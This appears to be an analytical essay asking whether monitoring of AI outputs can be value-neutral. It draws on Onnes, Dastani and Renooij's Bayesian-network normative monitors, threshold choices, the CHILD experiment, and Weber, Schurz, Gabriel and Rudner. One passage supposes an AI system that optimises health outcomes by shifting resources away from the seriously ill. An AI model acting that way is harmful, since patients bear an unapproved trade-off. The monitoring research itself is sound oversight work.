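# Can the Monitoring of AI Outputs Be Value-Neutral?

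## What a monitor does and what value-neutrality would require

An organisation that uses an AI system often runs a separate program to check its outputs, which engineers call monitoring. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses the word broadly, for any observation of an AI system in production that helps people find out whether it works as intended. In the narrower sense, a monitor compares the system's outputs with a stated expectation, while the system runs or afterwards, and reports the result. For example, a bank may use a monitor to check whether its loan model treats applicants fairly, and a hospital may use one to check whether its treatment model follows the hospital's rules.

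These expectations rest on value judgements, or decisions about what is good, bad, acceptable or worth its drawbacks. There is disagreement about whether the monitor adds any of its own. In *Monitoring AI systems*, the computer scientist Annet Onnes (2022) regards monitoring as a technical operation that assigns no value, because people outside the monitor decide what counts as wrong. Whether that position holds depends on what "value-neutral" means, since a monitor may be neutral in one sense and not in another.

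### A hospital example

Onnes starts with an AI system that recommends treatments. Developers train it on patient data from several hospitals so that it performs well in general, and each hospital then uses it under its own protocols. A recommendation may be medically sound and still violate the hospital's protocols.

Suppose this hospital has a rule that patients with severely reduced kidney function must not receive a certain painkiller. The rule is the prescription, which is the expectation that people outside the monitor set and that the monitor checks against. The monitor reads each recommendation together with the patient's record. When the AI system recommends the painkiller for a patient the rule covers, the monitor raises a flag, a report that the output appears to break the prescription.

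The check would be trivial if every record held an exact, current kidney measurement, but the last blood test is often weeks old, so the monitor has to estimate. It might compute the probability that each patient's kidney function has dropped below the limit. Someone must then set a threshold, the probability above which the monitor raises a flag.

In an invented example, a monitor checks 1,000 recommendations of the painkiller, 50 of them for patients whose kidney function really is below the limit. With the threshold at 50%, the monitor might flag 40 recommendations, 35 of them rightly. The other five are false alarms, meaning flags on outputs that do not break the prescription. The 15 violations it does not flag are missed violations. With the threshold at 20%, it might raise 90 flags, with 43 false alarms and only three missed violations. Whatever the figures, lowering the threshold on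 the same evidence can never add missed violations or remove false alarms.

Much monitoring software works without a prescription of this kind. Anomaly detection, which banks use to look for credit card fraud, builds a model of normal behaviour from past data (amounts, places, times, frequency of use) and flags deviations from it. Such a model is descriptive, in that it represents what usually happens. Onnes doubts that data on past behaviour can supply a prescriptive model, which would represent what ought to happen. Learning the intended behaviour from such data would only produce another model of the same process, much like the one being monitored.

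In the hospital, the two kinds of model can give opposite results. If the doctors have ignored the kidney rule for years, a descriptive monitor that learned from their records will pass the painkiller as ordinary practice. It may also flag an unusual but permissible treatment for a rare disease. The descriptive monitor is the more neutral of the two as long as it only reports that something is rare. Once a bank freezes a card because of such a report, however, the bank has adopted a prescription, roughly that unusual purchases need checking, which can't be derived from any amount of purchase data.

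### Three readings and five steps

At a minimum, "value-neutral" means that the monitor does not choose the prescription, a condition this report calls *external prescription*. In the hospital example, the drug committee writes the kidney rule, and the software checks compliance with whatever rule it receives.

A stronger claim is that the verdict follows logically from the prescription and the established facts, with nothing left to weigh. If the prescription bans the painkiller below a kidney filtration rate of 30, the measured rate is 24, and the AI recommends the painkiller, anyone who accepts these premises must accept that the recommendation violates the ban. This is a *deductive check*, and it requires a prescription of the right form. An instruction from the committee to treat elderly patients with dignity would also be external, but no verdict would follow from it until someone or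 something had weighed the case.

The most ambitious claim is that building and running the monitor requires no value judgement at all. Call such a monitor *value-free throughout*.

A monitor that applies an externally prescribed rule is not necessarily value-free throughout, though people slide from one idea to the other without noticing. In the hospital example, the committee wrote "severely reduced kidney function". An engineer turned that into a filtration rate below 30 and set the threshold for flagging at 20%, because she thought sparing a patient an injury was worth an unnecessary call to the ward. She had no hand in the rule, so the prescription is external, and each flag follows deductively from her settings, since a score of 23% exceeds 20%. Yet she decided how much nuisance to staff was acceptable for how much patient safety, and that is a value judgement on any ordinary understanding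 of the term. If the committee had picked the 20%, the engineer would only have typed in a number, but the committee would have made the value judgement instead. Much of the dispute about neutral monitoring is about how far such judgements can be moved.

Between the hospital's wish for a rule and a doctor's response to an alert there are five steps at which a value judgement could enter:

1. *Choosing the prescription.* Someone decides that the safety of kidney patients warrants a rule, and what the rule forbids. Nobody denies that this is a value judgement.
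2. *Translating it.* Translation turns a value, a law or a written policy into a condition that a machine can test. Here "severely reduced" becomes a number. A limit of 45 would protect more patients than a limit of 30 and would also deny more patients the drug.
3. *Establishing the facts.* The monitor needs the patient's kidney function, and somebody has to decide which record to trust when two disagree. Some facts do not exist yet. Mougan Navarro separates monitoring before predictions reach users from monitoring afterwards, when people can often collect the true outcomes; without those outcomes, accuracy and several measures of fairness are hard or impossible to compute.
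4. *Setting the threshold.* Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether the costs of error make this step a value judgement.
5. *Acting on the flag.* The hospital may block the recommendation, page a doctor, or file the flag for a monthly audit.

In most designs, people outside the monitor choose the prescription and respond to the flag, so the dispute over neutrality concerns translation, fact-finding and the threshold. This division can change. If a hospital sets the flag to trigger an automatic block, for example, the response becomes part of the monitor.

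### Weber, Schurz and the conditional verdict

The hope of separating factual findings from value judgements is much older than AI. Between 1913 and 1917 the German sociologist Max Weber defended this separation against the *Kathedersozialisten*, professors who advocated social policy from the lectern. By value judgements Weber meant "practical evaluations", a phrase from his essay known in English as *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*. In *Hypothetical value judgements*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2024) summarises Weber's argument that scientists can be objective only if they limit themselves to descriptive statements and keep these clearly apart from their own values, because neither logic nor experience can justify a value.

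Weber also saw that a scientist can study people's values without sharing them. A scientist who reports that a society condemns moneylending is making a factual claim about that society. It is likewise a fact that this hospital forbids giving the painkiller to kidney patients, and a monitor that stores this fact has not yet made a value judgment.

Schurz defends a version of Weber's position that leaves experts free to give advice. A categorical value judgement has the form "P is valuable". A hypothetical one is a conditional: if you accept this value, then you should accept that one too. Experts reach it by a means-end inference, whose premise is purely descriptive. In symbols, with □ for practical necessity and O for "it is obligatory (or valuable) that":

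□(A → B), therefore OA → OB

Given this patient's blood values, keeping the hospital's kidney rule requires withholding the painkiller. So if keeping the rule is obligatory, withholding the painkiller is obligatory too. A flag of this kind amounts to "if you hold this rule, this recommendation breaks it". It is conditional so that a doctor who thinks the rule is foolish can agree with the flag and still prescribe the drug.

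The inference works for necessary means but not for merely sufficient ones. Breaking through a wall lets in fresh air, but wanting fresh air does not justify breaking the wall. When several means would work, calling one optimal is itself a value judgment, so Schurz puts the weighing of benefits and drawbacks into the "if" clause, where the user of the advice has to accept or reject it. A monitor cannot apply a rule to give the safest adequate painkiller until someone has weighed kidney damage against stomach bleeding and untreated pain.

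Schurz gives an example from the pandemic. In December 2020 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, called a hard lockdown absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view, without weighing its harms against its benefits. A year later the academy presented two options, a rigid lockdown for everyone or contact restrictions for the unvaccinated alone. Citizens could then disagree with the option the academy preferred and still accept its science.

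He divides research into choosing a question, justifying an answer and applying it, and he requires neutrality only of the justification, which must be independent of fundamental values other than the pursuit of knowledge itself. Interests may decide which question gets asked, but he argues that a precisely stated question "screens off" those interests from the choice of method. For example, a drug company may fund a study of antidepressants because it sells them, but the best way to find out which one works doesn't depend on who pays for the study.

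Applied to monitoring, this argument places the choice of prescription before the neutral zone and the response to the flag after it. The argument is persuasive when the engineers receive a precise prescription. "Severely reduced kidney function" is not precise, and no monitor can screen for it until somebody defines it precisely.

Some words make the difficulty worse. Hilary Putnam and John Dupré have held that terms such as "rape" describe and condemn at once, so that nobody can separate the fact from the value. Schurz, following the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, answers that one can always state the description and then add the condemnation. But he offers his own split of the word only as an approximation, and a monitor that tests just the descriptive half misses whatever the approximation left out. That loss is small for a kidney value, but for "neglect" or "harassment" it could be most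 of what the people who wrote the rule cared about.

### Gabriel's two parts of alignment

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions, make a similar distinction. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the task into a technical part, how to encode values in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values to encode, if any. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the two parts are independent and engineers could therefore perfect the method now and add whatever values anyone chooses later.

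His reasons come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent has the same structure as a utilitarian, who looks for the act that produces the most happiness overall. Other moral views fit this structure less well, such as those that require only that people have *enough* of certain goods. Rights are harder still to fit, because a right rules out certain treatment of a person however much others would gain from it. Gabriel found optimising under constraints the most promising remedy, but designers must then specify the constraints fully in advance, and the agent tends to respect them only approximately. Kantian theories would need an agent that understands what a reason is, which he judged well beyond most systems of 2020. He concludes that the way people build agents may influence which values they can encode in them.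 He still considers openness to many values a good design aim, but one that developers have to work to achieve.

A machine that learned values from people, instead of having them written down, would still depend on a normative choice about whom it learns from. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward from the behaviour it observes. Gabriel argues that someone must still decide whose behaviour goes into the data, and whether to include people who are manifestly unethical. Similarly, if the hospital skipped the rule and trained its monitor on the decisions of good doctors, somebody would still have to decide which doctors are good.

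Only some of this applies to monitors. A monitor need not maximise any reward, and a logical rule can easily express a flat prohibition. But the available tools still make some values easier to monitor than others. A ban that applies at a given blood value is easier to check than a rule about dignity, so a hospital that wants a monitor may end up writing the kind of rule that is easy to check. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) makes the related point that possible targets of alignment differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data, which affects which technical approach is feasible.

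Later work is more critical of the division between technical and value questions. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) grants that the division conveniently narrows a research paper's scope, but objects that it obscures how the two sides interact. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), alignment is neither merely a technical problem nor a matter of determining the "correct" values. These objections challenge the idea that the two sides are independent, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to finish the engineering before the values are settled, or the reverse. They do not establish that the engineer who tests a blood value against a limit is making a value judgement.

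### Why people want the separation

The case for keeping value judgements out of machines is partly political. Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave submitted *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated* to a British review of AI in public services that opened in 2019. The paper, which appears in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Written evidence*, proposes a guideline for public servants: "Do not automate value judgements". By a value judgement they mean a concrete, practical judgement of the ethical worth of a course of action, including which ends to pursue, what means are acceptable and how to balance competing considerations. Under the guideline, AI systems should not make or substantially contribute to decisions that rest on potentially controversial value judgements without human oversight. The judgements should also be explicit, and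 the relevant human decision-makers should validate them as far as possible.

The three researchers argue that reasonable people disagree about such matters, and that voting, public consultation and the courts exist to reach judgements people can accept as a basis for collective action despite disagreeing. Officials carry out those judgements and answer for them, but they can hardly answer for a trade-off that sits unseen in software. This argument does not depend on Weber's view that values lack an objective basis. Even if moral experts were as reliable as astronomers, citizens might still want a say in the rules they live under.

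Nyrup and colleagues also warn of value judgements that nobody consciously made. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to optimise overall health outcomes, and the system does this by shifting resources from the seriously ill to patients with milder complaints. Its decisions then rest on the judgement that this trade-off is acceptable, though no programmer made that judgement or ruled the trade-off out. Monitors have a similar problem. The kidney monitor checks only for the kidney rule, so it will pass a recommendation to withdraw care from a dying patient, and busy staff may take the absence of a flag as clearance.

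They want public bodies to disclose the ends a system pursues, the constraints on its means, and the trade-offs it makes, including how well it performs on different types of case. They expect this disclosure to be easier than explaining the causes of a system's accuracy, since it depends largely on the judgements of designers and developers. They make a significant concession by accepting that designers make value judgements, and they ask that other people be able to see and approve those judgements. In the hospital, an external prescription would meet only part of this demand. The drug committee would also need to know who chose the limit of 30 and the threshold of 20%, and why, and it would need the authority to change both.

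## The Utrecht framework: a monitor that is told what to look for

In 2022, during a doctoral project at Utrecht University, Onnes concluded that monitoring is "a technical operation devoid of assigning value". Under her definition of a monitoring system, people outside the system choose the expectations.

The conclusion is hard to dispute because the definition of monitoring excludes choosing the prescription, and so excludes that value judgement. But the definition does not specify how a monitor uses an expectation to decide what to flag. In 2023, Onnes and two other Utrecht computer scientists, Mehdi Dastani and Silja Renooij, worked this out for a monitor that calculates with probabilities. Their formulas show which choices remain once people have supplied the prescription.

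### Four processes

The 2022 framework has four processes. People model the prescription by putting what they know and expect into a form that software can use. Developers train the AI system's own model on data. The AI system then produces a prediction or decision for each input. Finally, the monitor compares each pair of input and output with the prescription. Onnes classes this last process as deductive.

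The prescription and the AI system's model are kept separate, so a hospital can buy a treatment model that it cannot inspect and still check it against its own kidney rule. People model the prescription in advance, while the AI system and the monitor run continuously. Onnes prefers checking outputs as they appear to proving beforehand that a system will behave, partly because checking outputs this way doesn't require going through every possible input. She thinks monitoring is especially helpful for AI systems that keep learning while in use, because that learning undermines earlier guarantees about their performance.

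In this scheme, the value judgements are part of modelling the prescription. That can take a lot of work, as Onnes's example of a bank shows. The bank wants a monitor to make sure that its loan decisions are fair and stay fair, but she points out that it is unclear what "fair" would entail. The training data do not necessarily contain the answer, so the monitor needs information that the AI system lacks.

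Onnes suggests that norms could supply part of it. Following Brennan and colleagues' book *Explaining Norms*, she takes a norm to combine a principle about what should or should not happen with a social fact about whom it applies to and when. A bank might have the norm that its loan officers ignore an applicant's postcode when they decide on consumer credit. She admits that pointing to norms does not settle what the AI system should do or yet give the monitor anything it can process. The monitor cannot deduce anything until the bank has said what it means by fairness.

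Even a finished prescription doesn't fully specify the behaviour people intend. Onnes treats the prescription and the AI system's model as two partial descriptions of that behaviour, so many versions of it are compatible with both. Suppose the kidney rule names one painkiller and the AI system recommends a close chemical relative. The recommendation is fine on one version of what the hospital intended and breaks the rule on another. A verdict follows deductively only where all the versions agree, and elsewhere somebody has to say which version the hospital meant.

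### A prescription made of probabilities

Uncertainty about the patient adds to uncertainty about the rule. In *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023) observe that monitors built from plain rules tend to overlook uncertainty, and propose writing the prescription as a Bayesian network instead. The network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. A program can use the tables to calculate the probability of any combination of values.

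The normative model is the network that serves as the prescription. It includes the AI system's inputs and output, plus variables for the context, such as a local protocol or facts about the patient that the system does not use. Experts can build such a network by hand and read it afterwards, so the three researchers see it as a step towards the "glass box" that others had proposed for checking opaque systems.

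In an ordinary network, Pr(o | i) is the probability that output o actually occurs given input i. In a normative model, it is naturally read as the probability that o would occur if the people in this setting followed their norms. If the hospital's rules would lead a doctor to give the painkiller to two out of ten patients with these records, the model should assign that output a probability of 0.2.

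To compare an output with the model, Onnes and colleagues adapt a measure of conflict that Finn Jensen and others introduced in 1990. Engineers have used it to detect faults in production plants, where sensor readings that normally rise and fall together suddenly stop doing so. For observations e₁ to eₜ it is

confl(e₁, …, eₜ) = log [ Pr(e₁) · … · Pr(eₜ) / Pr(e₁ ∧ … ∧ eₜ) ]

where ∧ means "and". If the observations have nothing to do with one another, the fraction equals 1 and the measure equals 0. A positive value means that the observations occur together less often than they would by coincidence, so the model finds the combination incoherent.

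Applied directly to an AI system, this measure would blame the system for odd patients. Two test results that rarely go together would raise the conflict, whatever treatment the AI system recommended. The Utrecht group therefore calculate the conflict for the input and output together and subtract the conflict within the input. What remains is

IOconfl(o, i | c) = log [ Pr(o) · Pr(i) / Pr(o ∧ i) ]

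with every probability taken from the normative model in context c. The subtraction makes sense if the purpose is to check the AI system. A hospital that also wanted to catch mixed-up patient records would have reason to keep the original measure, because two incompatible test results are just what it would be looking for. Onnes had already written in 2022 that different measures pick up different things, and that people should consider which purpose each one serves.

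The formula becomes easier to read once Pr(o ∧ i) is written out as Pr(o | i) · Pr(i). The term Pr(i) then cancels, leaving

IOconfl(o, i | c) = log [ Pr(o) / Pr(o | i) ]

The measure thus compares the probability of the output before and after the model takes the patient's data into account.

### Two thresholds

A measure still needs a threshold. If a monitor simply flagged improbable cases, somebody would have to say how improbable is too improbable. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, their second paper of 2023, accept that for such a monitor the choice has to rest on expert knowledge, including knowledge of what false alarms and missed violations cost. The conflict measure looks as if it avoids this decision, because it has a natural zero. By default, the monitor flags when IOconfl is above 0, which happens exactly when

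Pr(o | i) < Pr(o)

The default rule raises a flag when the patient's data make the recommended treatment less probable than it would be without them. The group cautioned in its first paper that a value above zero indicates only this, and that whether it is reason enough to flag may depend on the domain.

The second paper confirms the doubt with a thought experiment in which the normative model has no information about the context and exactly the same probabilities as the AI system. This monitor has no information that the AI system lacks, so it has no grounds for flagging the system's output. The AI system always returns the most probable of its r possible outputs, which must have a probability of at least 1/r because the r probabilities add up to 1. Yet the default rule may flag this output, because a treatment can become less probable in light of the data and remain the best one available.

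To prevent this, the researchers replace zero with a "dynamic" threshold, log(r · Pr(o)). The monitor now flags when

log [ Pr(o) / Pr(o | i) ] > log [ r · Pr(o) ]

Removing the logarithms gives Pr(o) / Pr(o | i) > r · Pr(o). Dividing both sides by Pr(o) gives 1 / Pr(o | i) > r, which is the same as

Pr(o | i) < 1/r

The dynamic threshold on IOconfl varies with Pr(o) across outputs and contexts, but it corresponds to a fixed probability. With three possible treatments, the monitor flags any recommendation to which the normative model assigns a probability below one third. The context matters only because the model calculates Pr(o | i) within it.

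The two rules can disagree in both directions. Suppose a hospital's AI system chooses among three painkillers, so that r = 3 and the dynamic rule flags a recommendation whose probability given the data is below 0.33. For one patient, the normative model gives the recommended drug a probability of 0.5 before it takes the data into account and 0.4 afterwards. IOconfl is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22 in natural logarithms. That is above 0, so the default rule flags the recommendation, but it is below the dynamic threshold of log(1.5), about 0.41, so the dynamic rule does not. For another patient, the drug's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2. IOconfl is now log(0.5), about −0.69, so the default rule does not flag the recommendation. The dynamic threshold is log(0.3), about −1.20, so the dynamic rule does flag it.

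It is not obvious which rule a hospital should want. The default rule flags a recommendation when the data lower its probability, whereas the dynamic rule flags one that remains improbable given all the data. If the other two drugs stand at 0.3 each for the first patient, the default rule has flagged the drug that the hospital's model ranks highest, and the doctor may reasonably wonder why. For the second patient, the data doubled the drug's probability, but the model still gives the alternatives a combined 80%.

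The cut-off of 1/r depends on how finely the developers divide the possible outputs. If they split one of the *other* painkillers into a high and a low dose, r rises to 4 and the cut-off drops to 0.25. The monitor then passes a recommendation at 0.3 that it used to flag, although nothing about the patient, the drug or the hospital's rules has changed. The rule is also more lenient when there are more options. With three drugs, it passes a recommendation at 0.4 even if the model gives another drug 0.5, and with six possible diagnoses it would pass anything above about 0.17. The rule flags every recommendation that scores lower than an alternative only when there are exactly two outputs.

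Neither rule accounts for how much harm a wrong recommendation would do. The cut-off is the same for a drug that could destroy a patient's kidneys as for one that might cause a headache. One could lower the dangerous drug's probability in the network until it falls below the cut-off, but then the probabilities would no longer express how often the norms permit that drug.

A flat ban causes a different problem. If the context includes a recent blood test and the hospital forbids the drug outright at that value, the normative model gives the drug a probability of zero before conditioning on the AI system's input. IOconfl then becomes zero divided by zero. The second paper excludes such cases from its analysis. The simplified test, Pr(o | i) < 1/r, would still catch the violation, and so would an ordinary if-then rule. The conflict measure is useful mainly where the facts or the norms leave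 some doubt, which is also where a verdict is hardest to deduce.

### The heart-disease experiment

To find out how much the choice matters, Onnes and colleagues compared three monitors on CHILD, an existing Bayesian network for the preliminary diagnosis of congenital heart disease from information reported over the phone. Its developers built it by hand from the knowledge of medical experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital for Sick Children in London. The Utrecht group used the full network as the normative model. For the AI system they used a reduced version that kept only the disease and the reports on grunting, carbon dioxide, the chest X-ray and a heart condition abbreviated as LVH.

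These four reports can combine in 40 ways. The researchers paired each combination with the disease to which the simulated AI system gave the highest probability. They then placed each input-output pair in six contexts, formed from three age groups and the presence or absence of birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen at birth. The full network included age and birth asphyxia, but the simulated AI system did not. Each monitor calculated its verdicts on all 240 cases from the same normative model.

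| Monitor | Raises a flag when | Flags in 240 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen's original measure, threshold 0 | the reports and the diagnosis together are incoherent | 28 |
| IOconfl, default threshold 0 | the reports make the diagnosis less probable | 12 |
| IOconfl, dynamic threshold | the diagnosis has a probability below 1/r | 5 |

All three monitors passed 202 of the cases. At least one monitor flagged each of the other 38, but only six of these were flagged by more than one monitor, and only one by all three. Each monitor also flagged some input-output pairs that another monitor passed in every context, so the stricter monitors' flags were not simply the worst cases from the others' longer lists.

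In one pair, the reports mentioned no grunting and no LVH, the X-ray was asymmetric or patchy, and the simulated AI system diagnosed Fallot, a congenital heart defect. Jensen's measure flagged this in all six contexts, while IOconfl with the default threshold flagged it in none. IOconfl is Jensen's measure minus the conflict within the input, so the incoherence must have been among the reports. With the dynamic threshold, the monitor flagged the diagnosis in only one context, that of babies in the youngest group (up to three days old) who had suffered birth asphyxia. The reports had not made Fallot less probable in those babies, since the default threshold would then have flagged it too, but its probability was still below 1/r. A doctor would probably find this last result the most useful, because it identifies a specific kind of patient for whom the diagnosis should be checked again.

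The experiment could not establish whether that impression is right, because there was no independent record of which diagnoses were really unacceptable. The researchers say that judging the monitors would require a paediatric cardiologist's expertise and insight into the quality of the network. Nobody can therefore say how many of the 28, 12 or 5 flags were false alarms, or how many violations each monitor missed.

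CHILD also calls for caution as a test of *normative* monitoring because its probabilities express what doctors believed about which diseases go with which symptoms. It contains no hospital protocol, and nothing in it forbids a medically correct diagnosis. A flag from this network suggests that the AI system may be mistaken about the baby's heart, but according to the first 2023 paper, a normative model should check adherence to norms, not the quality of predictions. The experiment shows that the measure and threshold can change the flags when everything else stays the same, but not how the method would handle a rule that a hospital had adopted.

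### What happens to the 2022 claim

The researchers conclude that the suitable measure and threshold will depend on the domain and on how serious false positives and false negatives (missed violations) are, so none of their monitors is necessarily better than the others. Weighing an overlooked wrong diagnosis in a newborn against a cardiologist's wasted afternoon requires a value judgement. A formula can calculate the threshold only after somebody has decided how much each error matters.

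This leaves part of the 2022 claim intact. The prescription was external to the monitors, and the final check is deductive. Once the network, measure and threshold are set, each flag follows by arithmetic, and two people with opposite views on medicine would calculate the same result. But the experiment undermines the idea that supplying a monitor with a prescription is enough to make the rest technical. All three monitors had the same prescription and the same facts, yet their results differed on 37 of the 38 cases that any of them flagged.

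Onnes could reply that the measure and the threshold belong to the prescription, so people outside the monitor should choose them as well. That would fit her definition, but it would make the prescription much larger than a statement of what people expect from the AI system. The hospital would have to say, for example, whether it wants a warning when the patient's data count against a drug that is still the best of the three. A committee of doctors could discuss that if someone put it to them in those words. It's harder to imagine them choosing between 0 and log(r · Pr(o)), and they might leave that choice to the engineer.

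Another possible reply is that the choice may be technical after all. Moving a single threshold, as in the painkiller example, trades missed violations against false alarms, so the two have to be weighed against each other. But the three Utrecht monitors differ in *which* cases they flag, not just in how many. One of them might have both fewer false alarms and fewer missed violations than the others, and then anyone who dislikes errors would prefer it, however they weigh the two kinds. Finding this out would require the ground truth that the experiment lacked. It would also settle only the comparison between these three, since a hospital could still make the best one stricter or more lenient.

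The Utrecht group regarded the matter as open. In slides from July 2023, Onnes and colleagues asked "What do we want to monitor for?" under the heading of responsible hybrid intelligence, meaning settings where people and AI systems work towards the same goal. They also asked how expectations arise in context, and described their current research as translating expectations of acceptable behaviour into the network.

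### Filling in the network

The later work studied that translation. Experts who build a Bayesian network must draw the arrows and then fill in the probability tables, and the tables can matter as much as the arrows. *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* (Onnes, Dastani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two networks that have the same diagram. In both, lung cancer (prior probability 20%) and coronary artery disease (25%) can each cause chest pain. The networks differ only in how probable chest pain is when a patient has one of the diseases, both or neither.

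| Probability of chest pain | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Lung cancer only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Coronary artery disease only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Neither disease | 0.30 | 0.10 |

For a patient with chest pain, the first network puts the probability of coronary artery disease at about 30%. If the doctor then learns that the patient has lung cancer, this rises to about 35%. In the second network, the probability starts at about 52% and falls to about 29%, because the cancer already accounts for the pain. Statisticians call this fall "explaining away", and the designers of this type of diagram had it in mind. The first network has the right arrows, but its probability moves in the wrong direction.

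Either network could serve as a prescription. Suppose an AI system diagnoses coronary artery disease from chest pain alone. The only possible outputs are disease and no disease, so the dynamic rule flags anything below 50%. A monitor using the first network would flag the diagnosis at 30%, and a monitor using the second would pass it at 52%. The experts who supplied the numbers would have decided the result, perhaps without realising that they were setting a standard.

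The 2024 paper proposes attaching explicit constraints to these reusable diagrams, which their users call idioms. To guarantee explaining away, the probability of pain with both diseases multiplied by the probability with neither must not exceed the product of the two probabilities with one disease alone. The second network satisfies this constraint (0.90 × 0.10 < 0.75 × 0.70), but the first does not (0.80 × 0.30 > 0.50 × 0.35). According to Onnes and colleagues, such constraints reduce the number of "subjective modelling decisions" about particular values. They also make those decisions easier to trace than in methods that train an AI system on human feedback, where each person's contribution becomes a data point. But many different sets of numbers satisfy the constraint, and they may lead to different flags.

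Another paper by Onnes and Renooij (2026), *Maximum Entropy-Based Quantification for Probability Elicitation in Bayesian Networks*, is about how to set the probabilities. The principle of maximum entropy selects, from all the probability distributions that fit what is known, the one that adds the least information. If experts have said nothing about three treatments, it gives each a probability of one third. This is a sensible convention for describing ignorance. Whether it is sensible for prescribing what should be done depends on the treatments, since a hospital that has not yet discussed a dangerous drug may not want its monitor to give that drug the same probability as the other treatments.

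According to Utrecht University's *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc*, the project aimed to model norms, laws and ethical considerations transparently enough for the people concerned to update them and see which ones an AI system violates. The university lists the project as completed on 1 September 2025. The group's plans in 2023 included finding methods to elicit norms from experts and evaluating the measures with such experts on realistic tasks. The later papers contribute to the first of these plans. Renooij's *Publications*, a list that runs into 2026, includes no further conference paper with Onnes on normative monitoring itself.

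## Whether setting a threshold requires a value judgement

The Utrecht researchers concluded that the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Philosophers of science had faced the same problem seventy years earlier, when they asked how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis. If that decision is a value judgement, the decision about when a monitor should flag an output seems to be one too.

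### Rudner's argument

Critics of value-free science used to point out that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices like everyone else. The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), found such arguments "utterly too frail". Defenders of neutrality could answer that the choice of a problem comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement inside the research itself. His argument goes like this:

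1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner says we would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would not need to be as sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Most of all, he would like to know whether they consciously considered the question in that form.

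Ordinary statistics requires the same choice. A researcher who tests a hypothesis has to pick a significance level, and at the 5% level the test will report an effect in about one in twenty cases where there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the levels in common use. Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence.

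Rudner claimed that any adequate account of scientific method has to include the weighing of errors. He left the question of what goes through scientists' minds to psychology and sociology. The distinction matters for monitors because an engineer may well leave the threshold at the software's default without thinking about errors, or could even choose it at random. She can therefore set a threshold without making a value judgement. But she needs one to justify the threshold when a nurse asks why it is 50% and not 20%, because she can't answer that question with facts about kidneys or software.

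### The monitor's version

For a monitor, the hypothesis is that a particular output breaks the prescription. Let p be the probability that it does, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_MV the cost of a missed violation. "Cost" covers anything people consider bad, such as pain, injury or wasted time. Suppose for now that correct verdicts have no cost.

| | Output breaks the rule (probability p) | Output is fine (probability 1 − p) |
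|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | C_FA |
| No flag | C_MV | 0 |

The expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) · C_FA, and the expected cost of not flagging is p · C_MV. Flagging is the better choice when

p · C_MV > (1 − p) · C_FA

Adding p · C_FA to both sides gives p · (C_FA + C_MV) > C_FA, and therefore

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_MV)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the monitor does not flag a recommendation with p = 0.2. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the monitor flags the same recommendation. Two hospitals that agree on every fact about the patient could therefore get different verdicts because they weigh the errors differently.

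The right threshold depends only on how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a kidney. This ratio can also be worked out from the threshold, because a threshold t is right only for someone who thinks a missed violation is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The engineer who chose 20% for the kidney monitor was treating a missed violation as four times as bad, whether or not she thought of it that way. Someone who keeps a default of 50% is treating the two errors as equally bad.

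In the invented example with 1,000 recommendations, lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% caught 12 more violations but added 38 false alarms. That is an improvement only to someone who thinks one missed violation is worse than about 3.2 false alarms (38 divided by 12).

In practice, correct flags also have a cost, because a doctor has to read them. Schurz discusses a similar case, in which experts must decide whether to warn a town about an earthquake. Evacuation costs the same whether or not the earthquake comes, so it is worthwhile when the probability of an earthquake exceeds the cost of evacuating divided by the cost of being caught at home. At a probability of 5%, people should leave if being caught would be more than 20 times as bad as leaving. The monitor's formula gives the same rule when each error's cost is the cost of the wrong verdict minus the cost of the right one. If every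 flag costs c and an unflagged violation costs m, then C_FA is c, C_MV is m − c, and the threshold is c/m.

### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that a scientist who accepted hypotheses would have to make value judgements, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He argued that their proper role is to give other people probabilities, which those people can combine with their own values when they decide what to do.

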